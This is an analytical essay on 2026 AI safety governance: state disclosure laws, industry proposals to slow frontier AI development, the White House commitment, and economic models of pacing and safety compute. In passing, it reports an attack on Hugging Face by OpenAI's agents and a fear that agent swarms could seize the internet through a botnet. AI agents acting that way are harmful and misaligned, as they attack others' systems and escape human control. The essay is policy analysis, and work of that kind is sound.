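State laws can penalize companies for false or missing safety statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

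Published frameworks let outsiders see when a company revises its promises, but not how much compute or money it devotes to safety, so a company could comply while devoting very little. Brundage and colleagues also find that the California and New York laws leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI and help with self-harm, the kind of harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

A fine deters a false statement only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what the company gains from the statement. In the earlier example, a careless company gains 3 from a lie that people believe. If a quarter of such lies are caught, the fine has to exceed 12. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

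The Illinois audits could show whether a company follows its framework in daily work, which the published text can't show. But if auditors check a company only against its own framework, the company can make the audit easier by writing a weaker framework.

None of these measures would expose a company that calls for strict rules in public and fights them in private. Legislators could do so by publishing the amendments that companies send them.

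## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

AI companies often say they would do more for safety if their rivals did too. In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of several companies said so within weeks of each other, which made the claim easier to test. If competition is all that holds a company back, it should welcome a shared limit and accept outside checks on compliance. It should also take any safety step that wouldn't make it fall behind, without waiting for its rivals.

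### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

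He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
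- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe and the evaluators would confirm that they had, but no one would be required to stop training.

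Embedded evaluators address hidden action directly, because with an employee's access they could notice a shortage of safety compute like Superalignment's while it was happening. But the public also has to trust the evaluators, and Mills reports concerns that they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) dates the essay to Saturday 12 September. Altman and Musk responded favorably within days. According to Fudenberg and Koh, over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would need.

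### The White House commitment

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of several technology companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, to have outsiders assess them, and to have an independent board committee review reports on their controls.

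The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". Trump called it "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the commitment legal force.

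The four points don't mention speed, so a company could meet all of them and train new models as fast as before. They could still help staff concerns reach the board. According to Duball, the New York Times reported around the time of the meeting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives called for faster testing. An independent board committee might have heard those concerns, but only if someone other than those executives wrote its reports.

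### Doubts among the staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, has since been invited to give talks to current employees. He told Mills in September that the companies were full of "conflicted feelings and internal discussion", with staff asking whether they should stop and whether they were "the good guys". Kokotajlo doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely, and wants the leading companies to stop using their compute to improve their models.

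His account is secondhand, and employees who go to hear a prominent critic may be more worried than their colleagues. But an agreement that covered only releases wouldn't resolve their doubts, because a company could keep training stronger models for its own use.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare their models by perplexity, and suggested they could base shared limits on it (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and usually report its logarithm, the loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

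The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next fragment of text rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Under the proposal by Pachocki, the chief scientist, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

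On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said that companies should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

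Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

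Each company also measures loss on its own private code. Suppose two companies have equally good models, but one company's code is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict. Its model might have a loss of 0.74 and the other's 0.78. A shared limit of 0.76 would stop the first company and let the second continue. The choice of measure can decide who has to stop first, so each company has a reason to favor one that makes its own models look less advanced. Nothing suggests that either company chose its position for that reason.

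| Proposal | What a company would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Admit embedded evaluators now; later, keep to agreed limits on progress | The evaluators, with governments involved in the later steps |
| Joint Commitment, September | Monitor its models, empower oversight staff, accept outside assessments and set up a board committee | Outside assessors and the company's own board |
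| OpenAI, November | Stay below each limit until it has shown sufficient safeguards | No outside body named |
| Kaplan, December | Help develop better shared measures for limits | Embedded evaluators |

In November Amodei also outlined a possible US law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement. It would make most of the voluntary steps in the table mandatory.

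### Reasons to keep going

While their leaders discussed slowing down, the companies had strong financial reasons not to. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and Mills writes that they faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

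The companies also had to earn a profit on the trillions of dollars going into AI, which according to Mills means outpacing competitors. A joint slowdown would ease their fear of losing customers to each other. It would help less with the cost of chips and data centers, because the companies would have to pay those bills on the same schedule while waiting longer for better products.

The government wanted to win as well. Trump wrote in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down. After the White House meeting, Amodei himself said that everyone needed to work together to win the race and "win safely".

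Legal pressure worked in the other direction. Duball reports that OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. These claims were too new to show how much accidents might cost the companies.

### When would two firms hold back?

Soon after Amodei's first essay, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper on whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can see what the other is doing and can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate that is slower than a firm's full speed. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

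A racing firm always advances at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the threshold advance along it together, and a firm with a lead may wait for its rival to catch up. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress at full speed and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, and safety rises at a fraction *g* of full speed. If the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold, the result depends on two cutoffs:

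(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

If *α* is 50 per cent a year, *β* is 30 per cent and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 10 and 25 per cent a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 10% to 25% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 25% | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The first cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing together adds 10 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is below 10 per cent. The second cutoff applies to a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. By slowing for a while, the leader gives up 25 percentage points of growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile if the hazard is above 25 per cent.

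The companies' claim that they would slow down if others did fits the middle range, where each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing but loses by slowing alone. That loss can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader that races throughout gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit flow. If it slows until its rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396, or 1.5 per cent less. In this range, firms that trusted each other to pace could do so without a fine. In the lowest range, trust wouldn't be enough, and they would need a law or some other outside pressure.

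Faster safety progress favors pacing. If safety in the invented example rose at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 10 per cent. Patience also favors pacing when the hazard grows as capabilities move further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later danger. If going public made companies care more about the next few quarters, it would therefore make pacing harder. An agreement can also come too late, because even under the pacing strategy, firms race on when capabilities are so far above the threshold that they would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

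Hidden models are another obstacle to joint pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose models take time to earn money, create risk and become visible to rivals. In the middle range, joint pacing then survives only if this delay is short enough. With the original invented numbers and a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, it survives a delay of up to about five months at a hazard of 11 per cent, and about eleven months at 12 per cent. Joint racing also becomes a possible equilibrium at every level of hazard. This supports Amodei's emphasis on evaluators inside the companies, who could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. But an unreleased model can also do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the analysis leaves out part of the danger.

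The model's other assumptions are strong. It includes only two firms, and both know where the safety threshold is. If one company thinks the hazard is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 30 per cent, they will disagree about which game they are playing. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. The most important assumption for the gap between what companies say and what they invest is that safety advances at the same rate whatever they spend on it, so the model can explain why a company might slow down but not how much it would invest in safety.

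### Who gives up the compute?

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines how companies divide compute between safety and other uses. A company that wants more compute for safety has to take it from capability research or from customers. Taking it from customers reduces their service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety knowledge time to build up but also prolongs exposure to existing models and postpones any benefits customers would have gained from the finished system.

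The model covers one company that starts with 5 per cent of its compute in safety research, during a period of rapid progress that would last 18 months at full speed. The company's total compute doubles every six months. The risk of a permanent loss of human control grows with capability, and each addition to safety knowledge reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimize this risk but may not delay any capability by more than 12 months or reduce customers' service by more than a fixed amount. In the main case that amount is 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

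In this case taking the compute from customers works well, especially if the company uses more of it early, because early safety knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come and customers lose less while compute is scarcer and the models are weaker. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent if it is 75 per cent at full speed, and to 14 per cent if it is 25 per cent. Either way, the total hazard over the period falls by about half. The best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

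These percentages come from a scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. Whether compute for safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on how the research chips can be used once the research is complete. If they can serve customers straight away, finishing late loses more, and the compute should come from customers. If they can't serve customers, delay loses less, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes when customers' share of compute after completion falls below 63.5 per cent. A large research budget also reduces the loss from slowing down. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking compute from capability research loses less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip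 the research frees.

The model has a regulator and a deadline but no actual rival, so it can't show whether a company would choose any of this for itself. It does weaken the claim that a company can't do more for safety until others agree. Moving compute from customers to safety research wouldn't put a company behind in capabilities, though it would cost money. If revenue fell by the same 11.5 per cent as service, an imaginary company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter would lose $1.15 billion a quarter, and less revenue could mean less compute later. That is a serious sacrifice for a company under pressure to justify its valuation, but a company could make it without a treaty. Neither Amodei's three steps nor Altman and Brockman's two principles set a minimum share of compute for safety.

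### What had happened by early December

The companies did make some sacrifices. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Both companies had also published their loss curves. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the companies hadn't agreed on a common limit or even a common scale, and no US law required them to slow down.

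Some of this seems to be more than talk, but the steps that required a sacrifice were either temporary or disclosures about capabilities, and when rivals are close, knowing each other's capabilities can make them less careful. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if companies fix the limits in advance and let someone else check them. Without those two things it is about right, because nobody could show that a company had broken a limit it measured itself and was free to loosen. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute had a similar weakness.

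Another reading is that the companies wanted to write their own rules. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei also wanted governments to require other companies to do something Anthropic had already promised to do. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose a slowdown, which gives rivals time to catch up. Such a company could still gain if the safety requirements were too expensive for smaller competitors.

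Amodei's November proposals fit this reading less well. He wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the draft bill that leaked in October was much less generous to the states, so Anthropic's lobbying on the next bill will be better evidence than the essay.

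Amodei says competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

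Most plausibly, the companies sincerely wanted a slower race but had so far accepted only sacrifices they could limit or reverse. One inexpensive next step would be to let the same outside evaluators measure the loss of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a shared set of unpublished text. They would have to calculate it per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. That would address Kaplan's objection about incomparable scales, though not the one about reinforcement learning, and neither company would have to slow down first.
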